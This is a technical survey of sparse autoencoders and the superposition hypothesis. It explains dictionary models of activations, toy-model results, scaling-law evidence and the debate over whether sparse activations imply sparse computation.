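# Sparse dictionaries of neural network activations: superposition and what it implies for approximating computation

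## Activations, dictionaries and superposition

Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next. To understand how a network arrives at an output, researchers try to break these lists into meaningful parts. They commonly learn a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and describe each list as a weighted sum of a few of them. The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer can store many more features of its input than it has numbers, provided that few of the features are active at once, which might explain why such a sparse description exists. The hypothesis covers only what a layer stores, so a sparse description of the stored features does not guarantee a sparse description of how the network computes with them.

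A transformer language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer produces a list of d numbers, the activation vector h, where d is the width of the layer. This vector is an arrow in a space of d dimensions, with one axis for each number. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) uses a small open model, Pythia-70M, in which d is 512 for the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

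In some layers the network applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, for example a ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such layers, because the nonlinearity makes those axes different from other directions in the space. The residual stream has no such special axes, since one could rotate the whole space and undo the rotation in the weights that connect to it without changing what the model computes.

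Some neurons, such as the curve detectors in image classifiers, come close to responding to a single property of the input, which would make them monosemantic. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an image model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. These labels need some caution, because a human observer decides what counts as one property. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that the inputs that most strongly activate a random direction look coherent about as often as those that most strongly activate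 a trained neuron.

### The dictionary model

If the axes are the wrong parts, other directions may be better ones. Call a property of the input that the network represents a feature, for instance "the text is in French". In the linear model, feature i has a fixed direction wᵢ and, on each input, a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the feature is absent. The activation vector is then

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ + error,

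with at most k of the n strengths different from zero. The n directions form the dictionary. Usually n exceeds d, while k is far smaller than n. The error holds whatever the chosen directions leave over, and activations for which it stays small are dictionary-sparse.

This formula is a substantive claim when one dictionary is used for all inputs, k is well below d, and the error is still small. If k could be as large as d, the formula would hold for every network, and for random noise as well, because any d independent directions can be combined to give any vector in d dimensions exactly.

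An activation vector can be sparse in a dictionary even when all its neurons are active. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons and 20 active features, and each feature's direction has 512 nonzero entries. Unless the features' contributions happen to cancel, all 512 neurons are active, but the dictionary and the strengths of the 20 active features describe the vector completely. In the special case where the dictionary directions are the neuron axes, a sparse vector has few active neurons.

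The formula also gives each feature a single direction, which is a stronger assumption than linearity. Chris Olah distinguished the two assumptions in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He takes linearity to require that features combine by addition and that a more intense feature is a longer vector. A feature can meet both requirements and still occupy several dimensions. If a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the days of the week might be better understood as one continuous shape than as seven directions, and a dictionary could only cover that shape piece by piece.

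### What superposition means

The usual short statement, repeated in a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is that a network's hidden states encode more features than they have dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so with more features than that, some directions must overlap. A readout along one of them then picks up the others:

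wᵢ · h = |wᵢ|² fᵢ + the sum over all other features j of (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ, if the error is zero.

The second term is the interference. Whether the layer still represents feature i depends on whether some readout can get fᵢ back in spite of it. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, build both points into their definition. A set of features is in superposition if

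1. the directions overlap, meaning that each feature's direction has a nonzero inner product with that of at least one other feature in the set; and
2. the values are recoverable, meaning that a single readout returns every feature's strength to within a chosen tolerance.

The recovery score, R², is one minus the ratio of the readout's mean squared error to the feature's variance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the feature's average.

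Strictly, two overlapping features in a layer of a thousand dimensions could meet this definition. Elhage and colleagues instead require the directions to be linearly dependent, which they always are when n is greater than d. The interesting case is when a layer has more features than dimensions and all the features are recoverable. Two mathematical results make this plausible. The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a d-dimensional space grows exponentially with d. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering signals from few measurements, shows that one can often reconstruct a vector with few nonzero entries from fewer measurements than it has entries.

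It is tempting to take polysemantic neurons as evidence of superposition. A rotation shows why they are not enough. Take two neurons and two features, and let each feature have its own neuron, so that h = (f₁, f₂). Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. The activation vector becomes

h = ((f₁ − f₂)/√2, (f₁ + f₂)/√2),

and both neurons respond to both features. An observer who looked at either one would call it polysemantic. But the two directions are still perpendicular, and simple arithmetic restores the values without any error: f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2. There is no overlap, hence no superposition. Polysemanticity depends on the axes from which one looks, whereas the angles between feature directions stay the same under any rotation.

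Superposition does not make every neuron polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues developed both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons under superposition. Polysemantic neurons also appear in toy networks that have more dimensions than they need. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much from other causes.

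### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case of superposition by hand. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are each on (1) with probability p and off (0) otherwise, independently of each other. The layer has one dimension, in which f₁ has direction +1 and f₂ has direction −1, so its activation is h = f₁ − f₂. The readout estimates f₁ as ReLU(h), which is h when h is positive and zero otherwise, and f₂ as ReLU(−h).

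| Active features | Probability | h | Estimate of f₁ | Estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first only | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| second only | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| both | p² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readout is right in three cases out of four. It fails when both features are on, because they cancel and the layer looks as if it were empty. The mean squared error for each feature is therefore p². The variance of a feature that is on with probability p is p(1 − p), so the score is

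R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is about 0.89 at p = 0.1 and about 0.99 at p = 0.01, so one dimension comes closer to holding both features as they become rarer.

A linear readout cannot do this at any p. Its best score is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. If each feature has variance v, the covariance of f₁ with h is v and the variance of h is 2v, so the score is v²/(v · 2v) = 1/2. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. When only the first feature is on, this estimate is about 1/2 instead of 1, and when only the second is on, it is about -1/2 instead of 0. The ReLU removes the second error. A poor score from a linear probe, the standard test of whether a layer holds some property, therefore does not show that the property is missing.

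Sharing the dimension helps only if the features are rare enough. The alternative is to give the dimension to the first feature and drop the second. If the readout then always reports zero for the dropped feature, the total error is p, compared with 2p² for the shared code, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that this is a weak baseline, since guessing the dropped feature's average does better. That guess lowers the error to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) extends the comparison to many independent features with the same small p. Storing one more feature as the opposite of an existing direction gives a gain of order p and adds an error of order p², so a layer that stores only as many features as it has dimensions is never optimal.

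Much of this depends on the features being independent. Prieto and colleagues trained small networks to compress and restore twelve features whose correlations ran in a circle, like those of the months of the year. With six to ten dimensions, a network with a ReLU in its readout arranged the features in opposite pairs, as in the example above. With fewer than six, it arranged them in a circle, as a purely linear network did. Interference helps in the circular arrangement because it reflects the correlations between features. In text, for example, "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so part of the signal for one word is a fair guess at the other. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear when a linear readout reaches the tolerance, and non-linear when only some other readout does. Two independent features in one dimension are in non-linear superposition, at least for tolerances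 smaller than 1/2.

### Sparse autoencoders

The directions in these examples are known, but in a trained network we have to estimate them from activations. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described small patches of nature photographs as sums of a few learned patterns. They minimised the squared error of the description plus a penalty for spreading activity over many patterns. The resulting patterns were short oriented edges, much like the stimuli to which cells in the visual cortex respond. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues studied word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier language software used to represent words. They found that the vector for "tie" was roughly a weighted sum of vectors for its senses, such as the garment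 and the drawn match. They wrote every word vector as a sum of at most k out of about 2,000 "atoms" plus an error, which is exactly the dictionary model. According to the history in *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025), Yun and colleagues applied sparse coding to a transformer, BERT, in 2021. The next year Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* replaced the older fitting procedures with a small neural network. In 2023 Cunningham and colleagues applied such networks to language models, as did Bricken, Templeton and colleagues in *Towards Monosemanticity*, which split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, by the count in Anthropic's summary of the paper.

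That small network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. In the version of Cunningham and colleagues it has an encoder, which estimates the strengths c from the activation vector, and a decoder, which rebuilds the vector from them:

encoder: c = ReLU(Mh + b)

decoder: ĥ = Mᵀc = c₁m₁ + … + cₙmₙ

Here M is a matrix with n rows, b is a list of n offsets, and the row mᵢ is the i-th dictionary direction. Each of the n hidden units is a latent. It is a candidate for a feature, and may or may not match one that the network uses. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

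‖h − ĥ‖² + α(|c₁| + … + |cₙ|).

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises activity and pushes weak strengths to exactly zero. The researcher sets the balance between them with α. Each row of M has length one; otherwise training could reduce the penalty without worsening the reconstruction, by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer. Other SAEs, including Conjecture's, give the encoder and decoder separate weights. In all these versions, the encoder is a linear map followed by a ReLU, the same type of readout that worked for two features in one dimension.

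Conjecture first tested the method on artificial data with twice as many known directions as dimensions. The SAE recovered the directions almost completely, even when its dictionary was several times larger than the true one, but only for values of α within a range about a factor of ten wide. When the penalty was too weak, the SAE reconstructed the data well but found the wrong directions. A low reconstruction error is therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found the right directions, and for real activations the true directions are not known, so the results can't be checked against them.

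Researchers therefore mostly judge an SAE by three indirect measures. The first is the average number of active latents per token, which corresponds to k. The second is the unexplained variance, which is the mean of ‖h − ĥ‖² divided by the variance of h. Neither means much alone. For example, a dictionary made of the d axes and their d opposites reconstructs every vector perfectly, with up to d latents active, but we learn nothing from it that we couldn't learn from the neurons. The third measure is how much the language model's next-token prediction loss increases when ĥ replaces h. This can detect errors that are small in size but fall along a direction on which later layers depend, which unexplained variance misses. But it tests the reconstructed vector as a whole, so a different dictionary with the same reconstruction would get the same score.

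### Three meanings of "sparse subnetwork"

People sometimes infer from a dictionary with few active latents that the model contains a sparse subnetwork. The term "sparse subnetwork" has at least three meanings, and each needs different evidence.

Sparsity can mean that only a small part of a network is active on any one input. In an SAE, that part is the k latents active on a given token. The next token may activate an entirely different set, so all n latents can be used over a page of text even though k is small. This is the only kind of sparsity the dictionary model assumes, and it applies to the values in a layer, not to the connections between layers.

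It can also refer to a fixed part that suffices for one task. Cunningham and colleagues looked for something like this in a task where the model completes a sentence about one named person giving something to another. They ran the model on a version of the sentence with a different recipient, copied the strengths of selected latents into the original run, and counted how many they had to copy before the model's predictions came close to those for the altered sentence. They needed fewer latents than principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance. This is evidence that a small set of directions carries the relevant information at one layer, but it does not identify the connections by which earlier layers put the information there. Nor does a small circuit for one task imply a simple network, since a thousand such circuits, each for a different task, could together use every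 weight.

Finally, it can refer to a network with sparse wiring, where most connections are zero whatever the input. Elhage and colleagues use this sense when they suggest that trained networks are noisily simulating "larger, highly sparse networks". Sparse activations do not imply sparse wiring. A network can connect every unit to every unit in the next layer and still have only twenty units active at a time. Conversely, all the units in a sparsely wired network may be active at once. Inferring sparse wiring from sparse activations requires a further claim about how each feature depends on the features before it.

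## The view that a network imitates a larger sparse network

Elhage and colleagues suggested that a trained network is a noisy version of a much larger one, which has a neuron for every feature and hence no interference. This is a stronger claim than that a layer stores many features. On this view, a layer's dictionary lists the neurons that the larger network would have. Nobody has built the larger network; it is a description of what the trained network computes, up to some error.

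Elhage and colleagues also use the idea of a larger network to define a feature, as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They concede that this definition is slightly circular, but it allows for features that people do not yet understand.

The argument for the hypothesis is a chain of five steps:

1. Data such as text have a very large number of features, and each is rarely active.
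2. A network can lower its loss by storing more of these features than a layer has dimensions.
3. Nonlinear functions remove most of the resulting interference.
4. The network also computes new features from features that share neurons.
5. A wider network with one neuron per feature could therefore do the same work without interference.

Step 1 is plausible for language. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models can give facts about people with little public presence, including several members of their own team, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens. The evidence for steps 2 to 4 comes mostly from toy models, in which the researchers know the features because they defined them.

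### The toy model

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list of feature strengths and then tries to restore it. It works as follows.

1. The input is a list x = (f₁, …, fₙ). Each strength is zero with probability 1 − p, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. On average, k = pn features are active.
2. A matrix W with d rows and n columns compresses the input to h = Wx. Its columns are the feature directions, so h follows the dictionary model with no error.
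3. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a list of n offsets. Before the offset and the ReLU, entry i is |wᵢ|²fᵢ plus the interference from other active features.
4. The loss is the squared error on each feature, multiplied by an importance Iᵢ that the researcher chooses, and added up over the features.

Without the ReLU, the best solution keeps the d most important features and drops the others, however rare they are. With the ReLU, it depends on how rare the features are. In one experiment, a network had to represent five features of different importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

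To see why rarity matters, sort the inputs by how many features are active:

loss = (1 − p)ⁿL₀ + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹L₁ + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²L₂ + …

L₁ collects the losses on inputs with exactly one active feature, L₂ those with two, and so on. L₀ only penalises positive offsets. For a fixed n, L₁ outweighs all the later terms as p shrinks. If only feature j is active, the output for another feature i is ReLU((wᵢ · wⱼ)fⱼ + bᵢ). This is zero whenever the two directions have a negative inner product, and a slightly negative offset also makes it zero for small positive inner products. The offset weakens the active feature too, but a longer direction can compensate. Interference therefore adds very little loss on inputs with one active feature, and most of the remaining error comes from features that are active together.

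The solution changes abruptly as p falls. For two features in one dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared the loss of keeping only the first, keeping only the second, and storing both in opposite directions. Each loss varies smoothly with p and with the relative importance of the features, but the best choice switches where two of the curves cross, and trained networks switched in much the same way. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, they measured the fraction of a dimension that each feature has to itself:

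Dᵢ = |wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one and the sum includes j = i. A feature perpendicular to all others has D = 1, and one in an opposite pair has D = 1/2. The trained features clustered at such fractions, including 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reran the experiment with 20 dimensions and up to 160 features, and found that the more features there are per dimension, the less rare they need to be before sharing dominates. Its first results also contained an error that is easy to repeat. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, features have no reason to share, yet 82% of them appeared to be in superposition when each was absent 99% of the time. This happened because training had stopped too early.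 Rare features provide few examples to learn from, and a half-trained network can look like one in superposition.

### Three directions in a plane

The triangle is small enough to work by hand. Take three features in two dimensions, with directions at 120 degrees to each other:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each pair has an inner product of −1/2. With no offset, the first output is therefore ReLU(f₁ − f₂/2 − f₃/2), and the other two follow the same pattern.

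| Strengths | h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (t, 0, 0) | (t, 0) | (t, −t/2, −t/2) | (t, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.4, 0) | (0.8, 0.35) | (0.8, −0.1, −0.7) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (t, t, t) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

Recovery is exact at any strength when only one feature is active. With all three equally active, the directions cancel and h is the same as when nothing is active, so, as Shi and colleagues note, no readout can tell the two cases apart. More generally, adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves h unchanged. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three features are red, green and blue, then a dark red, (1/3, 0, 0), and a salmon, (1, 2/3, 2/3), both give h = (1/3, 0).

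The two middle rows fail for a different reason. The layer has kept the information, but the toy model's ReLU readout is too simple to recover it. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, h determines the strengths uniquely as long as at most two features are active. Subtracting the smallest of the three pre-ReLU numbers from all three and multiplying the results by 2/3 recovers the strengths. For (0.8, −0.1, −0.7), this gives the correct values, (1, 0.4, 0).

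How much the collisions matter depends on how often they occur. If the features are independent and p = 0.01, all three are active on one input in a million. Features in text are not independent, but their dependence can help. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on features that tend to occur together. The networks represented these features in perpendicular directions where there was room, and the interference fell between features that never occur together.

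### When sharing is optimal

The expansion of the loss above relies on inputs with one active feature, but a language model probably has many features active on each token. Training could also have missed better solutions that do not share. Several analyses from 2026 address both problems.

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves bounds on how much a network can gain by sharing. Its model replaces the ReLU with an odd power, t^q, removes the offset, and allows negative strengths. The gain is how far the loss falls below that of a network that always outputs zero. If the directions are perpendicular, or if the network is linear (q = 1), the gain is at most of order pd. With overlapping directions it can reach order pd^q, provided there are more than d^q features and p is no larger than about 1/d^q. For q = 3 and d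 = 10, this is a hundred times as much, up to constant factors. A power helps because it shrinks small numbers more than large ones. Cubing reduces an interference of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves a strength of 1 unchanged. When features are less rare, the upper and lower bounds no longer meet, so the best possible gain is unknown. The bounds do not apply to the ReLU.

*Emergent phases of superposition* keeps the ReLU and considers larger networks, for instance with 10,000 equally frequent features of which 50 are active on average. Its theory treats interference as random noise and compares two costs. A dropped feature adds an error of order k/n, whatever the width. A stored feature adds an error of order (k²/(nd)) log(n/k), because more active features mean more noise and more dimensions mean less. The ratio of the second to the first is

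k log(n/k) / d.

When d is well above k log(n/k), the optimal network stores every feature. When d is smaller, it drops some features entirely, even though all are equally frequent and important, but it still stores more than d features. Trained networks followed this prediction closely. If some features are more frequent than others, storing them all requires a larger width.

Rarity alone doesn't guarantee that sharing dimensions between features is best. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and colleagues, with a quadratic activation, in which sharing is optimal only if the features' kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a feature, after centring, divided by the square of its variance. It is high for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. Very rare features normally meet this condition, but the threshold may not apply to other models.

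For toy models, steps 2 and 3 are well supported by experiment and mathematics. Ivanitskiy and colleagues add a proof that the ReLU readout can identify the active features, even when there are many of them, if the directions are spread out enough. However, in all of this work, the network's task is to reconstruct its input. A language model has to predict the next token, so it benefits from storing a feature only if that feature helps with the prediction.

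### Evidence from scaling laws

The most quantitative evidence from language models concerns scaling laws, in which loss falls as a power of model size. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) derive such a law from interference. They use the toy model with unequal feature frequencies, usually with the frequency of feature i proportional to 1/i^α. They control the degree of superposition by adding a training term that either shrinks the feature vectors or pulls their lengths towards one.

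In weak superposition, the network stores the most frequent features and ignores the others. The loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. It follows a power law in the width d only if the frequencies also follow a power law, and when their exponent α is above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/d^(α − 1).

Under strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference. If only feature j is active, it adds an error of about (wᵢ · wⱼ)² to the output for feature i. When unit vectors far outnumber the d dimensions, their inner products are typically no smaller than about 1/√d, which makes the squares about 1/d. The loss should therefore halve when the width doubles, almost regardless of the feature frequencies. This held in the toy networks unless the frequencies were very uneven, in which case the loss fell faster. At a given width,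 networks with more superposition also had a lower loss.

Liu and colleagues then looked at four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction was the corresponding row of the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for every token. The mean squared overlap between these rows fell roughly as 1/d. They fitted the loss with

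loss = C/d^a + a constant,

where the constant depends on the model family and the test data, and found a = 0.91 ± 0.04. From published results for the Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06. Both are close to the predicted value of 1, though a little below it.

This is a striking match for such a simple model, but it supports less of the chain than it might seem to. The head has to fit more than fifty thousand tokens into at most a few thousand dimensions, so the token vectors have to share dimensions by design. The models could still have given rare tokens vectors close to zero, as under weak superposition, and it is informative that they did not. But the analysis of overlaps covers only the head and leaves out the layers in between, where most of the computation happens. Random directions would also produce the 1/d overlap, so it isn't evidence that training arranged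 the vectors carefully.

The fit also does not isolate the effect of width, because wider models in these families are generally deeper too. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to the intermediate layers falls at a similar rate, which would leave the exponent near 1, but they did not test this. They also did not solve their toy model rigorously. *Emergent phases of superposition* reports that the loss in its networks fell as 1/d only above the width at which every feature is stored. Below that point the loss depended only weakly on width, so a network can be in superposition without following the law.

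Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, separated the effect of width from that of size by training small language models of 152 shapes at twelve fixed parameter budgets, from 0.3 to 50 million. The number of parameters grows roughly as depth times the square of width, so at a fixed budget a wider model has to be shallower. The depth of the best shape grew roughly as the 0.46 power of the budget, so the best use of extra parameters was not simply to add width. They also computed a measure of how strongly a model's outputs respond to changes in its inputs and how much these responses overlap. At budgets of 10 million parameters or more, shapes with a lower loss also had lower values of this measure, with correlations of at least 0.95 within each budget. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters there was almost no correlation. The measure doesn't count features, so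 even the strong correlations don't establish that interference between stored features causes the loss.

### Computing absolute values

Step 4 is the one that turns a claim about storage into a claim about imitation. Elhage and colleagues tested it by training a network to compute the absolute value of every feature. The strengths now range from −1 to 1 when a feature is active, and the network is

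hidden layer: h = ReLU(W₁x)

output: y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

Computing |f| for one feature f needs two neurons, one for positive and one for negative values, since |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f). With three features and six neurons, training produced exactly this solution.

In the next experiment, the network had 100 features and only 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When the features were often active, each neuron served a single feature. When they were rarely active, the network computed approximate absolute values for more than 20 features, and many neurons served several features at once. The neurons for the most important features tended to remain monosemantic. Many others had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for some secondary ones. These resemble neurons in language models that look meaningful at their strongest activations but respond to a mixture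 at weaker ones.

Elhage and colleagues worked out how one such network limits the damage. Suppose that a neuron has the value

g = ReLU(2f₁ − f₂/2),

and that it adds g/2 to the output for the first feature and 2g to the output for the second. There are three cases to consider:

- If only the second feature is active, with f₂ = −t, then g = t/2. The second output receives t, which is right, and the first receives t/4, which is a small error.
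- If only the first feature is active, with f₁ = t, then g = 2t. The first output receives t, which is right, but the second receives 4t when it should be zero.
- To prevent this large error, another neuron that is active when f₁ is positive subtracts a large amount from the second output. The total falls below zero, and the output ReLU turns it into zero.

The neuron thus confines nearly all of the interference to one direction, where a second neuron can cancel it. But the network misses the second feature when f₁ is also positive, which is acceptable if the two features rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues found two instances of this pattern in the network, along with a few weights that the pattern does not explain.

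This was the first trained example of computation in superposition, but the setting is easier than the one the hypothesis requires. The network received every feature as a separate input and had a separate output for each, so only the layer in between was in superposition. In a language model, a layer would have to read features that already overlap and write its results into a space where they overlap again. The task also handles each feature separately, whereas even a simple function such as the AND of two features combines them. Elhage and colleagues could not quantify the benefit, because making features rarer also makes the task easier, so losses at different levels of sparsity are not comparable.

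### What the larger network would look like

If all five steps hold for a layer of a language model, the corresponding layer of the wider network would have n neurons, one for each feature, and each neuron would be zero unless its feature was active. Only about k neurons would be nonzero on any one input. With 10,000 features and 20 of them active, for example, 99.8% of the neurons could be removed for that input without changing the result.

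Something like this is true in the toy model. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) notes that the network uses a column of W only when the corresponding feature is active, and that ablating the other columns has little effect on the output. This is nearly true by construction, because the input lists each feature's strength, and a strength of zero multiplies the feature's column by zero. The input to a real layer is an activation vector in which the features are already mixed, so it does not list their strengths separately.

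If the hypothesis is right, it explains why networks don't use one neuron per feature. In an ordinary network, a neuron uses the same amount of computation whether or not it is active, so sharing neurons lets the network represent more features with the same computation. Elhage and colleagues argue that if only active neurons used computation, each shared neuron could be split into separate ones without adding any, and sharing would probably no longer be optimal. Mixture-of-experts models partly meet this condition because they divide their neurons into blocks and run only a few blocks on each token, so Elhage and colleagues expect them to have less superposition.

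The hypothesis also suggests a cause of adversarial examples, small changes to an input that greatly change the output. Because features interfere, slight changes to many unrelated features can add up to a large change in the readout of one. In the toy networks, vulnerability to adversarial examples more than tripled as superposition formed, and it tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues are hesitant to extend this to real networks, where adversarial examples have good alternative explanations.

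The five steps imply that few neurons of the wider network are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues also claim that the connections between its neurons are sparse, which does not follow from these steps.

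## The view that sparse activations do not give sparse computation

Some researchers think we should find a network's parts by decomposing its computation, or the weights that carry it out, rather than by building a dictionary of its activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that a sparse dictionary decomposes a mechanism's inputs and outputs but not the mechanism itself. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, compare a network to a computer program. A programmer can reason about a function with five arguments, but hardly about one with 32,000, even if every argument has a clear name. An SAE for a layer of width 1,000 has roughly 32,000 latents.

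This view is compatible with the claim that layers store features in superposition. The disagreement is about whether sparse activations are any evidence about the connections between features.

### What a good reconstruction guarantees

Suppose that an SAE reconstructs h with an error of at most e, so that ‖h − ĥ‖ ≤ e. Let F be the rest of the network, which turns h into the output. F has Lipschitz constant L if the distance between two outputs is never more than L times the distance between the two inputs. It follows that

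‖F(h) − F(ĥ)‖ ≤ Le.

If e is small enough, replacing h with its reconstruction hardly changes the output. This argument does not depend on sparsity, since rounding every number in h would give the same guarantee if the error were the same size. The bound also does not restrict the internal structure of F.

In practice, the bound is usually too loose to use, because L describes the worst case. For example, suppose a linear F on 500 dimensions stretches one direction tenfold and shrinks the other 499 to a tenth. Its Lipschitz constant is 10, so the bound is 10e, but the output moves that far only if the whole error lies along the stretched direction. An error in a random direction typically moves the output by about 0.46e, roughly 1/22 of the bound. We can't rely on this smaller figure either, because we can't assume that an SAE's errors are random. Researchers therefore run the network on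 ĥ and measure the loss directly.

The bound gets worse with depth. If F consists of m layers, each with Lipschitz constant K, the layers together guarantee only L ≤ Kᵐ. For K = 2 and 20 layers, this is about a million. Errors also accumulate when one approximates every layer instead of just one. Poggio (2025), in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation*, derives a bound for this case, which one can obtain by swapping in the approximations one layer at a time. An error of e at layer i passes through m − i later layers, each of which can multiply it by K. The total is therefore at most

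e(1 + K + K² + … + Kᵐ⁻¹).

With 20 layers, this is 20e for K = 1 and about a million times e for K = 2, but it stays below 2e for K = 1/2. The derivation also assumes that each approximation is accurate on the activations that the approximated earlier layers produce. Researchers normally train an SAE on the original network's activations, so the error measured on those activations may not hold once several layers have been replaced.

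### Sparse layers with dense connections

Suppose two consecutive layers each have 10,000 features, of which 50 are active at a time, and every feature in the second layer depends on every feature in the first. Both layers are dictionary-sparse, but there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million connections between their features.

An ordinary layer with random weights behaves like this. Let the input features have strength 1 when active and random directions wⱼ of length one in a space of 1,000 dimensions. Let output i be

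gᵢ = ReLU(uᵢ · h − 18.2),

where the entries of uᵢ are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, drawn from a normal distribution. The connection from input j to output i has the weight uᵢ · wⱼ, which is practically never zero. With 50 active inputs, uᵢ · h is the sum of 50 such weights and has a standard deviation of about √50, or 7.1. It exceeds 18.2 about 0.5% of the time, so about 50 of the 10,000 outputs are active, and a different input activates different ones.

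By comparison, in a layer with sparse wiring, each output depends on only 20 of the inputs and is active when at least two of those 20 are. If 50 random inputs are active, about 45 outputs are active too.

| | Dense wiring | Sparse wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Active inputs, out of 10,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Active outputs, out of 10,000 | about 50 | about 45 |
| Connections in total | 100 million | 200,000 |
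| Connections leaving active inputs | 500,000 | about 1,000 |
| Connections from active inputs to active outputs | about 2,500 | about 90 |

The two cases differ only in their connections, so fitting a dictionary to each layer separately would give nearly the same sparsity in both.

On any one input, we need all 500,000 connections that leave active inputs to explain the dense layer's outputs. The 2,500 that lead to active outputs determine those outputs' values, but they don't explain why the other 9,950 outputs are inactive. For a typical inactive output, the positive weights from the active inputs add up to about 20, which would be enough to activate it, and the negative weights bring the sum back to around zero. We could delete the inactive outputs without changing the result on this input, but we would have to compute them first to know which ones to delete.

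Farnik and colleagues describe a similar pattern in language models. They trained SAEs on the inputs and outputs of MLP layers, which have a row of neurons between two linear maps. Ordinary SAEs gave sparse latents on both sides but dense connections between them, so the team added a penalty on the connections.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

Dense connections between latents do not prove that the computation is dense, because the latents may be the wrong units for describing it. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations from features of the model. Features of the activations capture the statistics of a layer, for instance by describing its activations in as few bits as possible. Features of the model are the ones it uses in its computation, and they may be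 different directions. One way to look for them might be to find the features that give the simplest diagram of the whole network, with the fewest connections.

In one of the post's examples, a layer of ten ReLU neurons approximates x² from a single number x. The output is w · a, where a is the list of the ten activations and w is a fixed list of weights. Only the direction w matters to the rest of the network. But as x changes, the activations also move in other directions, and a dictionary fitted to them will probably omit w and instead contain several directions that describe this movement. We can read w directly from the output weights, or from the gradient of the output with respect to a, which equals w on every input.

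In a real network, w would be harder to find because many such calculations share neurons. The post describes a hypothetical layer in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions. Each function uses ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average. Later layers use one direction for each function and ignore the by-products of its calculation. Those by-products may still look meaningful to a researcher because they are active on related inputs.

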